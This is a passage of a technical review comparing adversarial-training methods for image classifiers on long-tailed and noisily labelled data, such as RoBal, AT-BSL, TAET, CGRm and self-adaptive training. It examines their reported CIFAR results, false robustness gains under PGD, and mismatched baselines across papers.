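When labels are correct, the class prior is each class's share of the training set, so it doesn't need to be estimated. Logit adjustment then greatly improves adversarial training for the rarest class. In *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) trained ResNet-18, a small standard network, on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 0.02, which leaves 100 images of trucks, the rarest class. After plain PGD-AT, the network correctly classified 12.7% of unmodified truck images and 1.0% of truck images under PGD-20. With balanced softmax as the training loss, these figures rose to 63.2% and 22.0%.

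Averaged over all ten classes, clean accuracy rose from 52.71% to 68.43%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 27.57% to 32.27%. Most of the later methods try to narrow this gap.

### Clean accuracy is easy to raise

Wu and colleagues tried 15 changes to PGD-AT, most of them taken from ordinary long-tailed recognition. They used WRN-34-10, a much larger network than ResNet-18, at the same imbalance ratio. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of these changes.

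| Change to PGD-AT | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.33 | 29.30 | 28.15 |
| Logit-adjusted loss | 74.46 | 32.45 | 30.55 |
| Logit-adjusted prediction | 74.25 | 31.95 | 30.45 |
| Class-balanced sampling | 58.62 | 25.06 | 24.25 |
| Larger loss weights for rare classes | 64.33 | 34.53 | 29.01 |
| Last layer retrained for one epoch on balanced samples | 70.88 | 29.81 | 28.59 |
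| Last-layer weights divided by a power of class size | 73.84 | 39.05 | 28.23 |
| Cosine classifier | 56.59 | 29.38 | 27.23 |

Nine of the 15 changes raised clean accuracy by more than 7 points. Retraining only the last layer for one epoch raised it by 8.5 points, so the network's features already contained much of the information needed to recognise tail classes, but its decision boundaries were in the wrong place.

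Logit adjustment gave the largest gain in AutoAttack accuracy, though no change raised it by more than 2.4 points. It made almost no difference whether Wu and colleagues applied the adjustment in the training loss or only at prediction time. Boundary error rose with clean accuracy because most of the newly recognised images were easy to attack.

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues adjusted the logits in the attack, in the weight update, or in both. Adjusting only the attack raised clean accuracy from 62.29% to 64.09%, while adjusting only the update raised it to 71.33%. Adjusting both raised clean accuracy to 73.00% and AutoAttack accuracy to 28.28%, from 26.78% with no adjustment.

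### How a classifier can mislead PGD

Dividing the last-layer weights by a power of class size makes PGD less effective against the network without making the network more robust. It gives the best PGD-20 result in the table, a gain of almost 10 points, but the gain under AutoAttack is only 0.08 points.

PGD normally concentrates on the wrong class that the network is most likely to predict. In the earlier example of an attacked truck image, PGD weighted automobile 32 times as heavily as any other wrong class.

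Dividing all the logits by 100 leaves the order of the classes and every prediction unchanged, but brings all ten probabilities close to 10%. The loss gradient then gives automobile less than 4% more weight than the other wrong classes, so PGD moves towards the average of all nine. This direction depends only on the image's label and barely changes between steps, so twenty steps achieve little more than one.

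PGD also fails when logits are very large, because the gradient vanishes. When Wu and colleagues rescaled a trained network's logits, accuracy under PGD was lowest near the original scale and rose as the logits were made larger or smaller. Clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack did not change.

The misleading method used an exponent of 0.3, which divides the airplane weights by about 13 and the truck weights by about 4. This corrects some of the bias towards airplanes, which accounts for the higher clean accuracy. It also shrinks every logit at least fourfold, which weakens PGD. Multiplying all the weights by a common constant afterwards would restore their scale without changing any prediction, and would presumably remove much of the apparent gain in robustness.

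Larger loss weights for rare classes also produced a suspicious gain of 5.2 points under PGD-20 but only 0.9 under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues had combined the weights with focal loss, which tends to make a network less confident, so the logits were probably smaller here too. Logit adjustment adds a constant to each logit rather than rescaling it. It gained 3.2 points under PGD-20 and 2.4 under AutoAttack, so most of the improvement in robustness is real.

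### RoBal

Wu and colleagues built their own method, RoBal, around a cosine classifier. An ordinary last layer computes the logit for class $i$ as

$$\|W_i\|\,\|f(x)\|\cos\theta_i+b_i,$$

where $f(x)$ is the image's feature vector, $\theta_i$ is the angle between it and the weight vector $W_i$, and $b_i$ is a constant. Both lengths can cause trouble. The weight vectors of tail classes tend to be shorter, which biases predictions towards head classes. An attacker can also change a prediction by lengthening the feature vector, and Wu and colleagues found that successful attacks tended to lengthen it more than failed ones. A cosine classifier removes both lengths and uses $s\cos\theta_i$ as the logit, with $s$ set to 10.

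The cosine classifier was chosen because it had the smallest boundary error in the comparison, 29.36% against 34.18% for the ordinary classifier. Much of that difference comes from the cosine classifier's lower clean accuracy. Of the images that each network classified correctly, 48% were still classified correctly under AutoAttack with the cosine classifier and 45% with the ordinary one.

RoBal then adds margins to the training loss. For an image of class $y$, the margin over class $i$ is

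$$\frac{1}{s}\Big(\tau_b\log\frac{n_i}{n_y}+\tau_m\log\frac{n_y}{n_{\min}}\Big)+m_0,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of training images in class $i$ and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest class. The first term in brackets is logit adjustment. It demands a large margin for truck images over airplane, but the corresponding margin for airplane images is negative, so the loss tolerates airplane images that look somewhat like trucks. The second term gives some of that margin back to head classes, and $m_0$ adds the same margin for every class.

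With typical settings for CIFAR-10 ($\tau_b=1.5$, $\tau_m=0.3$ and $m_0=0.1$), a truck image has a margin of 0.69 over airplane. An airplane image has a margin of −0.37 over truck, which would be −0.49 without the second term. These differences are large, since cosines range from −1 to 1.

At prediction time, RoBal can also subtract $\tau_p\log(n_i/N)$ from each logit, where $N$ is the size of the training set. This helps when training has used only the uniform margin $m_0$. It adds nothing when training has used strong class-dependent margins, as expected, because both are forms of the same correction. RoBal also includes the KL term from TRADES.

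On CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 0.02, the complete RoBal method reached 74.51% clean accuracy and 32.04% AutoAttack accuracy. The logit-adjusted loss alone reached 74.46% and 30.55%, so the other parts together added about 1.5 points of robustness. On CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 0.1, RoBal and TRADES were about equally robust, with 18.69% and 18.68% AutoAttack accuracy, but RoBal's clean accuracy was almost 7 points higher.

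### AT-BSL removes the other parts

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) adds RoBal's parts to PGD-AT one at a time. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 0.02.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 54.91 | 28.05 | 26.75 | 21 |
| + balanced softmax | 70.21 | 31.91 | 29.48 | 21 |
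| + cosine classifier | 71.99 | 34.73 | 28.43 | 22 |
| + TRADES term | 69.31 | 34.87 | 28.64 | 39 |
| + class-aware margin (full RoBal) | 70.34 | 35.93 | 29.54 | 39 |

PGD-AT with balanced softmax achieves nearly all the robustness of the full method. The full method has an AutoAttack accuracy only 0.06 points higher, but takes nearly twice as long to train and uses almost twice as much memory. Yue and colleagues therefore kept only these two components and call the combination AT-BSL.

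The cosine classifier produced another false gain, raising PGD-20 accuracy by 2.8 points but lowering AutoAttack accuracy by 1 point. Yue and colleagues attribute the gain to vanishing gradients, but a more likely cause is that confining logits to between −10 and 10 weakens PGD by spreading the attack over too many classes. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't weaken it unless the gradient rounds to zero.

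RoBal's parts also depend on each other. On CIFAR-100, adding the cosine classifier and the TRADES term to balanced softmax lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 16.35% to 12.87%, and adding the class-aware margin raised it back to 16.42%. Testing the margin only in that last step would make it look essential, even though balanced softmax alone scored almost the same.

Yue and colleagues also found an error in RoBal's published code. Wu and colleagues reported results from the last epoch and said they did not use early stopping. But the code cuts the learning rate tenfold after every epoch from the 60th and a hundredfold after every epoch from the 75th, ending near $10^{-26}$, so the network effectively stops learning at epoch 60. When Yue and colleagues used the schedule described in the RoBal paper, robustness peaked at the first learning rate cut and then declined, so long-tailed data cause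 robust overfitting, as balanced data do.

They also varied the strength of the adjustment, $\tau$, from 0 to 20. On CIFAR-10, robustness was highest at $\tau=1$, the theoretically recommended value for clean data. Results on CIFAR-100 were less sensitive to $\tau$.

### Data augmentation

To reduce robust overfitting, Yue and colleagues used data augmentation, which randomly alters training images before the attack. Earlier work on balanced data had found that augmentation reduces overfitting without improving the best checkpoint. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, it usually reduced overfitting and improved the best checkpoint as well. With ResNet-18, all seven general-purpose techniques improved AT-BSL's best AutoAttack accuracy, while two specialised techniques, designed for long-tailed data and for adversarial training, lowered it slightly. RandAugment, which applies random operations such as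 rotation and brightness changes, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 31.78% to 34.24% at the best checkpoint and from 26.97% to 33.44% at the last.

They attribute the improvement to greater variety in the training images. RandAugment chooses from 14 operations, and restricting it to one usually gave no benefit. Three operations were harmful when used alone: inverting bright pixels, stretching the contrast automatically and equalising the brightness histogram. Yet adding these three to the other 11 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 32.12% to 34.24%, which supports the explanation that the gain comes from variety rather than any individual operation.

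Data augmentation does not always improve robustness. With ResNet-18 on the same data, adding RandAugment to PGD-AT without balanced softmax barely changed AutoAttack accuracy, from 25.76% to 25.90%, and lowered clean accuracy by 5 points. It slightly reduced the robustness of TRADES. With WRN-34-10, AutoAugment, a similar technique with a learned set of operations, raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD-AT from 27.07% to 31.64% even without balanced softmax.

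The paper's main result is that AT-BSL with AutoAugment has 6.66 points higher AutoAttack accuracy than RoBal on CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10. This gain can be divided up using results from different parts of the paper.

| Method | AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|
| RoBal | 30.49 | |
| AT-BSL with RoBal's training settings | 30.21 | −0.28 |
| AT-BSL with new training settings | 32.80 | +2.59 |
| AT-BSL with new training settings and AutoAugment | 37.15 | +4.35 |

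AutoAugment accounts for about two thirds of the 6.66-point gain, and the new training settings account for the rest. These settings use ten attack steps instead of five, larger batches, more epochs and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Simplifying the loss was meant to save time and memory, and it contributes nothing to the gain. RoBal also benefits from tuning its training settings, which raised its AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 from 29.54% to 31.61%, close to AT-BSL's 31.78%. AT-BSL's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.45 points over five runs, so the 0.17-point gap is weak evidence that it is more robust than the tuned RoBal.

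Adding generated training images helped more than any change to the loss. Yue and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the long-tailed data and used it to produce 100,000 new images per class. Adding these images raised the clean accuracy of AT-BSL with ResNet-18 by 3.7 points to 72.61%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.7 points to 39.48%. The generator learned from the same 100 truck images, so the gains must have come from better use of the existing data.

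### REAT and RobustLT change the attack

*Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training* introduces REAT, a method based on the observation that attacks on long-tailed data mostly push images towards head classes. REAT adds class weights to the attack so that the adversarial examples are more evenly distributed, uses balanced softmax, and adds a penalty that gives tail classes more room in the feature space.

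These additions make little measurable difference. With ResNet-18, Yue and colleagues measured an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.20% for REAT and 31.78% for AT-BSL. When they trained REAT for 100 epochs, like AT-BSL, its accuracy fell to 31.77%.

RobustLT, the method of Zhang, Guo and colleagues, changes the attack radius instead. During training, the attacker can change rare classes more than common ones. This pushes the decision boundary away from the rare classes, much as logit adjustment does. The radius for class $y$ is

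$$\epsilon_y=(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon+\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{j}P(j)\sqrt{\log K_j}}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the usual radius, $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by that of class $y$, and $P(j)$ is the share of class $j$. The setting $\alpha$ controls how unequal the radii are. The denominator keeps the average radius over all training images at $\epsilon$.

For CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 0.02, $K$ is 50 for trucks, so $\sqrt{\log K}$ is 1.98. Its average over the training set is 0.65, which makes the fraction for trucks 3.03. With $\epsilon=8/255$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the truck radius is

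$$0.5\times\frac{8}{255}+0.5\times3.03\times\frac{8}{255}\approx\frac{16.1}{255}.$$

Airplanes, the largest class, have a radius of 4/255, and automobiles stay close to 8/255. The network therefore trains with twice the test radius on trucks and half the test radius on airplanes. RobustLT also starts every class at a radius of zero and increases it gradually early in training, to keep the adversarial examples from shifting too quickly.

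Unequal radii are a weaker correction than logit adjustment. In the Gaussian example with a ten-to-one imbalance, the classes overlap too much for any choice of radii to move the threshold back to 0, while logit adjustment moves it there exactly. Logit adjustment also did better in experiments by Zhao and colleagues with a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Adding RobustLT to PGD-AT raised PGD-20 accuracy over the eight smallest classes from 13.19% to 18.60% but barely changed their clean accuracy, which went from 46.27% to 46.81%. Balanced softmax reached 22.75% PGD-20 accuracy and 64.35% clean accuracy on the same classes.

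RobustLT can be added to other methods, including AT-BSL. Zhang, Guo and colleagues report that it improved robustness for all six methods they tried, though the gains were smaller on ResNet-18 than on a wide network. They also found that setting $\alpha$ too large reduced robustness.

### TAET: two stages and no class counts

Class size is only a rough guide to which classes need help. Cats, for example, are hard to classify robustly, but logit adjustment treats them as a fairly common class. *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the current loss on each class.

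Training has two stages. For the first 40 of 100 epochs, the network trains on unmodified images with ordinary cross-entropy. This is cheap, since there is no attack, and it provides a stable starting point. Wang and colleagues found that it raised final clean accuracy by 7.19 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.04, compared with adversarial training from the start. The remaining 60 epochs use adversarial examples and a loss with three equally weighted terms:

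$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}L_c,\qquad \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}(L_c-\bar L)^2,\qquad \sum_{c}\Big(\frac{L_c}{\sum_j L_j}\Big)^2.$$

$L_c$ is the loss on class $c$, $\bar L$ is its average over the classes, and $C$ is the number of classes. The first term weights every class equally. The other two penalise differences in loss between classes.

Equal losses are not always a sensible target, because a network can reach them by getting worse at its best classes. Suppose two classes have losses of 1 and 3. The three terms are then 2, 1 and 0.625. Slightly increasing the loss on the better class raises the first term but lowers the other two by more in total, so gradient descent would make the network worse at that class.

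At an imbalance ratio of 0.1, Wang and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracies of 30.57% for TAET and 25.26% for AT-BSL with ResNet-18. These are averages over classes, a metric they present as new and call balanced robustness. It equals plain robust accuracy on the usual balanced test set, but their test set evidently had the same skew as the training data. Their accuracies for trucks are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 test images, and those for horses and ships are consistent with 166 and 129 images. The standard long-tailed recipe gives exactly these counts when each class starts with 1,000 test images.

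Wang and colleagues' result for AT-BSL is also surprisingly low. Yue and colleagues report 39.12% for AT-BSL at the same ratio with the same type of network, which is higher than TAET's own result. Wang and colleagues used the last checkpoint and Yue and colleagues the best, but at a ratio of 0.02 that choice makes a difference of only about 5 points, and the gap between their results is about 14. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues is probably a better guide. With a ResNet at a ratio of 0.02, TAET's PGD-20 accuracy was 1.3 points higher than balanced softmax's overall and 3.4 points higher on the eight smallest classes, but its clean accuracy was 4.6 points lower.

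Wang and colleagues found a smaller advantage for TAET on DermaMNIST, a naturally imbalanced set of skin images. TAET reached 21.74% accuracy under AutoAttack and AT-BSL reached 21.04%, with almost equal clean accuracy.

### Learning from a balanced teacher

Cho and colleagues found that adversarial training can make the rarest classes less robust than ordinary training does. Under PGD attacks with a small radius of 2/255, an ordinarily trained network was more robust on tail classes than an adversarially trained one, though much less robust overall. Balanced softmax recovers some of the lost robustness on tail classes, and they use two networks to recover more.

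The first network, the teacher, trains with plain PGD-AT for 30 epochs on a balanced version of the data. At a ratio of 0.02, each class in this version has 2,500 images, so the airplane class loses half of its images while each truck image appears 25 times. The second network, the student, then trains on the full long-tailed data with balanced softmax and an extra term that pulls its prediction for each attacked image towards the teacher's prediction for the unmodified image. Cho and colleagues call this self-distillation because both networks have the same architecture.

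The teacher can train good students even if its overall accuracy is low. On CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 0.1, its clean accuracy was only 35.71%, almost 10 points below AT-BSL's, but its PGD-20 accuracy on the ten rarest classes was 14.1%, compared with 12.4% for AT-BSL. It produced better students than teachers trained with RoBal, REAT or AT-BSL on the full data.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the student reached 70.81% clean and 34.32% AutoAttack accuracy, 2.4 and 2.1 points above AT-BSL. It recognised 36.9% of trucks under PGD-20, compared with 22.0% for AT-BSL. Robust overfitting almost disappeared, with AutoAttack accuracy still 33.74% at the last checkpoint. The teacher's predictions act as soft labels, which also reduce robust overfitting on balanced data.

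The paper's abstract reports a gain of 20.3 points for tail classes on CIFAR-10 under PGD. This figure is for a single class, trucks, and matches the difference between the paper's method (36.2%) and RoBal (15.9%) at the last checkpoint. At the best checkpoint, RoBal recognises 33.1% of trucks and the gain is 3.8 points.

The benefits of distillation and augmentation partly overlap. On CIFAR-100, the student without augmentation had an AutoAttack accuracy of 18.73%, and AT-BSL with AutoAugment had 18.66%. Using both distillation and augmentation gave 20.08%.

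### CGRm targets specific confusions

All of these methods treat a class as simply strong or weak. An attacked truck, however, is much more likely to become an automobile than a frog. Zhao and colleagues designed Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing (CGRm) to strengthen the particular boundaries that fail. Every ten epochs, it attacks part of the training set and records which classes the network confuses. For each pair of classes it then calculates

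$$G_{ij}=P_{ij}\,\sqrt{\frac{n_j}{n_{\max}}}\;A_{ij}.$$

$P_{ij}$ is the share of attacked images from class $i$ that the network assigns to class $j$, $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest class, and $A_{ij}$ is larger when the two classes lie close together in the feature space. The square root gives more weight to errors in which the network assigns an image to a head class. At a ratio of 0.02, the square root is 0.80 for automobile and 0.18 for ship, so trucks mistaken for automobiles count more than four times as much as trucks mistaken for ships, other things being equal.

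CGRm keeps the three largest values for each class and adds a penalty to the loss for the corresponding pairs of classes. For an attacked image of class $y$, the penalty for class $j$ is $\max(0,\,m-z_y+z_j)$, where $z_y$ and $z_j$ are the logits of the two classes and $m$ is the required margin. The penalty is zero when $z_y$ exceeds $z_j$ by at least $m$.

The method also includes a logit-adjusted loss on unmodified images, RobustLT's radii, and two sets of class weights that increase with a class's errors under attack. One set controls how much each class contributes to the robust part of the loss, and the other controls how closely the class's clean and attacked predictions must agree. Zhao and colleagues removed the parts in turn from a version based on TRADES, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 0.02. "Tail" means the eight smallest classes.

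| Version | Clean, all | Clean, tail | PGD-20, all | PGD-20, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CGRm | 68.29 | 62.39 | 34.92 | 27.06 |
| Without logit adjustment | 56.10 | 45.56 | 32.38 | 20.49 |
| Without contribution weights | 68.27 | 62.01 | 34.78 | 25.04 |
| Without agreement weights | 67.78 | 61.51 | 34.47 | 24.96 |
| Without confusion penalty | 67.92 | 61.67 | 35.41 | 24.61 |
| Logit adjustment without weights or penalty | 64.60 | 58.79 | 32.96 | 22.31 |

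Removing logit adjustment lowers clean accuracy from 68.29% to 56.10% but PGD-20 accuracy only from 34.92% to 32.38%. Five years earlier, Wu and colleagues also found that the adjustment added about 12 points of clean accuracy but only 2 to 3 points of robustness. It improves robustness more for tail classes, by 6.6 points in the later study, but makes head classes less robust, which reduces the average gain.

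The confusion penalty shifts robustness from head classes to tail classes without increasing total robustness. It raises PGD-20 accuracy on the eight smallest classes by 2.5 points, but the averages imply a drop of about 12 points on the two largest. Zhao and colleagues tested this only with PGD-20. An AutoAttack comparison would have been useful because the penalty acts directly on the logits.

They did use AutoAttack to test the complete method with WRN-28-10, another wide network. On CIFAR-10, CGRm added to PGD-AT reached 33.01%, slightly above RoBal's 32.29%. On CIFAR-100, RoBal was better, with 17.99% against 17.25%. The strongest result on CIFAR-10, 37.37%, came from adding CGRm to adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as its inputs. AWP alone reached 29.15%.

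### Baselines that do not match

Most of these papers compare their method with AT-BSL, but the results they report for AT-BSL differ widely. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 0.02.

| Addition or alternative to AT-BSL | Source | Network | AT-BSL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Yue and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 31.78 | 34.24 |
| Generated images | Yue and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 31.78 | 39.48 |
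| Self-distillation | Cho and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 32.27 | 34.32 |
| TAET | Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 19.79 | 25.30 |
| CGRm with PGD-AT | Zhao and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 29.64 | 33.01 |
| CGRm with AWP | Zhao and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 29.64 | 37.37 |

The AT-BSL figures for ResNet-18 differ by more than 12 points, which is more than any method in the table gains. A method that beats the baseline in its own paper therefore may not beat AT-BSL as other researchers have trained it.

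The wide networks show a similar discrepancy in clean accuracy. Zhang, Guo and colleagues report 77.09% for AT-BSL with WRN-28-10, while Zhao and colleagues report 67.65% for balanced softmax with a WideResNet, citing the same method. Much of the difference probably comes from augmentation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues report in a footnote that they used AutoAugment, which Zhao and colleagues do not mention. In Yue and colleagues' experiments with WRN-34-10, AT-BSL's clean accuracy at the last checkpoint was 77.27% with AutoAugment and 65.95% without it. If augmentation does explain the difference, CGRm outperforms a weakened version of AT-BSL in its own tables.

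The CGRm tables have other problems. For PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, they list 26.86% accuracy under PGD-20 and 28.90% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the stricter test, so accuracy under it should be lower for the same model. PGD's random starting point can cause a tiny reversal, but 2 points on 10,000 test images is too much. The same reversal appears on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The two tables probably describe different models or checkpoints, in which case the difference between them can't be used to check for a false gain. In the WideResNet results for TinyImageNet, balanced softmax and PGD-AT with RobustLT also have identical values in all four columns, which looks like a copying error.

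The best AutoAttack results on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with wide networks are almost equal across papers. CGRm with AWP reached 37.37% with WRN-28-10, and AT-BSL with AutoAugment reached 37.15% with WRN-34-10 two years earlier. Neither paper tested the two approaches together.

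## Correcting labels from the robust model's own predictions

A network trained on wrong labels often still predicts the right class for the mislabelled images. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, replaced 40% of CIFAR-10's training labels at random. At its peak accuracy, an ordinary network predicted the true class for about 80% of the training images, although only about 60% of the labels were right. Several methods use such predictions to correct labels during training. They add almost no computation because they need no second network, but they depend on accurate predictions, and a robust network's predictions are often less accurate than an ordinary network's.

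### Self-adaptive training

Huang and colleagues' method stores a target $t_i$ for each image, a list of class probabilities that starts as the given label. The target stays fixed for the first 60 epochs. After that, each epoch moves it a little towards the network's current prediction $p_i$:

$$t_i\leftarrow \alpha\,t_i+(1-\alpha)\,p_i,\qquad \alpha=0.9.$$

Suppose a truck is labeled "automobile", and the network assigns a probability of 70% to truck, 20% to automobile and 10% to the other eight classes together. If the prediction stays the same, the first three updates change the target as follows.

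| Update | Automobile | Truck | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.070 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.848 | 0.133 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.783 | 0.190 | 0.027 |

The label changes from automobile to truck at the 11th update. The number of updates needed depends only on the gap $d$ between the predicted probabilities of the true class and the given label: it is the smallest $n$ for which $0.9^n<d/(1+d)$. A gap of 0.5 takes 11 updates and a gap of 0.1 takes 23. If the network assigns its highest probability to the given label, the label never changes.

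The method also weights each image's loss by the largest probability in its target. In the example, the weight falls from 1 to about 0.48 as the target's probability is split between the two classes, then rises again as truck gains most of the probability.

The running average can replace a wrong label completely. Mixing the original label with the current prediction in fixed proportions would be simpler, but with 90% of the weight on a wrong label, the true class could never get more than 10%. Most of the method's benefit comes from being able to replace the label. When Huang and colleagues removed the running average, test accuracy fell from 92.64% to 72.00%, whereas removing the sample weights lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points. With the full method, the true class had the highest probability in 94.6% of the final targets.

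These results are from ordinary training. In adversarial training, Huang and colleagues tested the method only with correct labels, using it to replace the first term of the TRADES loss. It raised PGD-20 accuracy by 1 to 3 points and reduced robust overfitting. Since there were no wrong labels to correct, the gain probably came from softer targets, which fits Dong and colleagues' argument that attacked images should have less certain labels.

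*Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) continues this approach, also in ordinary training. It also updates labels with a weighted average, but it uses the network's intermediate features to make finer corrections.

### Temporal ensembling

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* leaves the given label in place and adds a penalty that discourages the network from fitting it too closely. The method, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's predictions on each unmodified image, again with a factor of 0.9. The loss on an attacked image $x'$ is

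$$L(f(x'),y)+w\,\|f(x')-\hat p\|^2,$$

where $f(x')$ is the network's prediction, $\hat p$ is the running average, rescaled to add up to 1, and $w$ rises gradually to 30.

For the mislabelled truck, the first term alone would push the prediction towards 100% automobile. With the penalty at full strength and a running average of 70% truck, 20% automobile and 10% for a single third class, the loss is lowest at about 25% automobile and 68% truck, so the wrong label still affects the network, but only slightly.

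On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, temporal ensembling raised PGD-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.74% to 50.59% at the best checkpoint and from 41.84% to 49.62% at the last. The paper argues for keeping every image because adversarial training needs a lot of data. It compares the method with co-teaching, in which two networks choose training images for each other and leave out those that seem mislabeled. Co-teaching was 4.5 points worse under 10-step PGD but only 1 point worse under AutoAttack, so the case for keeping every image is weaker than it looks from the PGD results alone.

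### What happens with random labels

The same paper trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. With TRADES, the network reached over 99% training accuracy on both clean and attacked images. On test images, its clean accuracy was no better than chance, and its accuracy under attack was 0.15%. PGD-AT did not converge, even with larger networks, other optimisers or a one-step attack. It did converge when the attack radius was only 1/255.

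Networks evidently have enough capacity to memorise random labels even under attack, so something in the PGD-AT objective must prevent it. The paper blames unstable gradients. A small change in the weights can change which attacked image is worst, and the gradient then jumps. If $J$ is the loss on the worst attacked image and $L$ the loss on the unmodified one, the paper proves that

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|\le\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|+2\epsilon K,$$

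where $K$ limits how quickly the gradient of $L$ changes with the image. When the two sets of weights are almost the same, the first term on the right nearly vanishes but the second does not. This upper bound only allows the gradient to jump. Measurements near the starting weights showed that it does change abruptly in PGD-AT, and much more smoothly in TRADES.

An experiment that changed the loss gives stronger evidence. TRADES first learns the labels of unmodified images and later makes the predictions robust. When the paper started PGD-AT in a similar way, with a loss on unmodified images that was gradually replaced by the adversarial loss, PGD-AT could also fit random labels.

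This also helps explain why PGD-AT fails when 80% of labels are wrong. In ordinary training at that noise rate, correctly labelled images initially produce larger gradients than mislabelled ones, so the network starts by learning the right pattern. In PGD-AT, the two groups' gradients are almost the same size, so the mislabelled images outweigh the correctly labelled ones because there are more of them. The network's predictions are therefore not useful for correcting labels.

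### Why self-correction weakens under heavy noise

Self-correction has to begin after the network has learned to recognise the classes but before it memorises the wrong labels. More noise makes the timing harder. When Huang and colleagues started correcting at epoch 40 instead of 60, accuracy fell by less than 1 point with 40% of labels replaced, but by 10 points with 80% replaced. They used ordinary training, and networks learn more slowly in adversarial training.

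Li and colleagues attribute the failure of self-adaptive training to this slower learning and to the lower confidence of adversarially trained networks. In the truck example, reducing the gap from 0.5 to 0.1 delays the correction from 11 epochs to 23. Meanwhile, each weight update pushes the network further towards "automobile", so the gap can close before the label changes.

Low confidence weakens temporal ensembling too. Suppose the network makes the prediction with the lowest loss in every epoch, and the running average follows it. If the average started at 70% truck and 20% automobile, truck would remain the top class for over 100 epochs, but if it started at 40% truck and 30% automobile, automobile would overtake truck after about 20.

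Li and colleagues tested PGD versions of both methods on balanced CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent.

| Noise rate | PGD-AT, best | Self-adaptive, best | Self-adaptive, last | Temporal ensembling, best | Temporal ensembling, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.92 / 47.83 | 72.79 / 45.39 | 70.61 / 44.37 | 82.49 / 50.37 | 83.00 / 49.33 |
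| 0.2 | 79.90 / 46.83 | 69.82 / 44.54 | 67.89 / 43.18 | 80.71 / 49.12 | 81.09 / 47.42 |
| 0.4 | 74.80 / 44.88 | 65.50 / 43.26 | 63.21 / 40.34 | 77.32 / 46.80 | 77.57 / 44.75 |
| 0.6 | 66.97 / 40.70 | 50.91 / 36.30 | 47.43 / 31.79 | 65.51 / 42.50 | 66.45 / 38.90 |

At a noise rate of 0.6, self-adaptive training has 16 points lower clean accuracy than plain PGD-AT at the best checkpoint. But it is 10 points behind even when every label is correct, so label noise explains only about 6 points of the gap. This implementation of self-adaptive training may also be weak. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* tested self-adaptive training with PGD-AT on the same type of network and got 82.81% clean and 50.21% AutoAttack accuracy with correct labels. The two papers' results for PGD-AT and temporal ensembling on correct labels agree to within a point.

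Temporal ensembling helps most late in training. At a noise rate of 0.2, its AutoAttack accuracy at the last checkpoint is almost 15 points higher than PGD-AT's. At 0.6, the advantage shrinks to 6 points, and at the best checkpoint it is less than 2. Neither method converges at 0.8.

Temporal ensembling can also reduce clean accuracy and robustness when the label errors follow a pattern. With asymmetric noise at a rate of 0.4, its best checkpoint has 71.59% clean and 43.52% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 76.22% and 45.59% for PGD-AT. If the network learns to classify many trucks as automobiles, its averaged predictions contain the same mistake, and the penalty reinforces it.

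### NRAT makes the loss tolerate wrong labels

Another approach leaves the labels alone and limits the damage they can do. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a wrong label that the network confidently rejects produces a very large loss. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nrat*, replace it with a loss whose values for all $K$ possible labels of an image add up to a constant $C$. If symmetric noise has a rate of $\eta$, the average loss on an image with true label $y$ is then

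$$(1-\eta)L_y+\frac{\eta}{K-1}(C-L_y)=\Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)L_y+\text{constant}.$$

Noise shrinks the loss but does not change which classifier minimises it, provided that $\eta$ is below $(K-1)/K$, or 0.9 for ten classes.

The new loss is the sum of two bounded terms. The first is the cross-entropy for the given label divided by the sum of the cross-entropies for all labels. The second, reverse cross-entropy, is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the other classes.

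NRAT uses this loss for the first term of TRADES. The second term averages the KL divergences in both directions between the predictions for the clean and attacked images. If the attack does not use the label, noise shrinks only the first term. With 40% symmetric noise, this has the same effect as raising $\beta$ from 6 to 10.8, which should favour robustness over clean accuracy. The equivalence is only approximate because Chen and colleagues generate the attacks with cross-entropy and the given labels.

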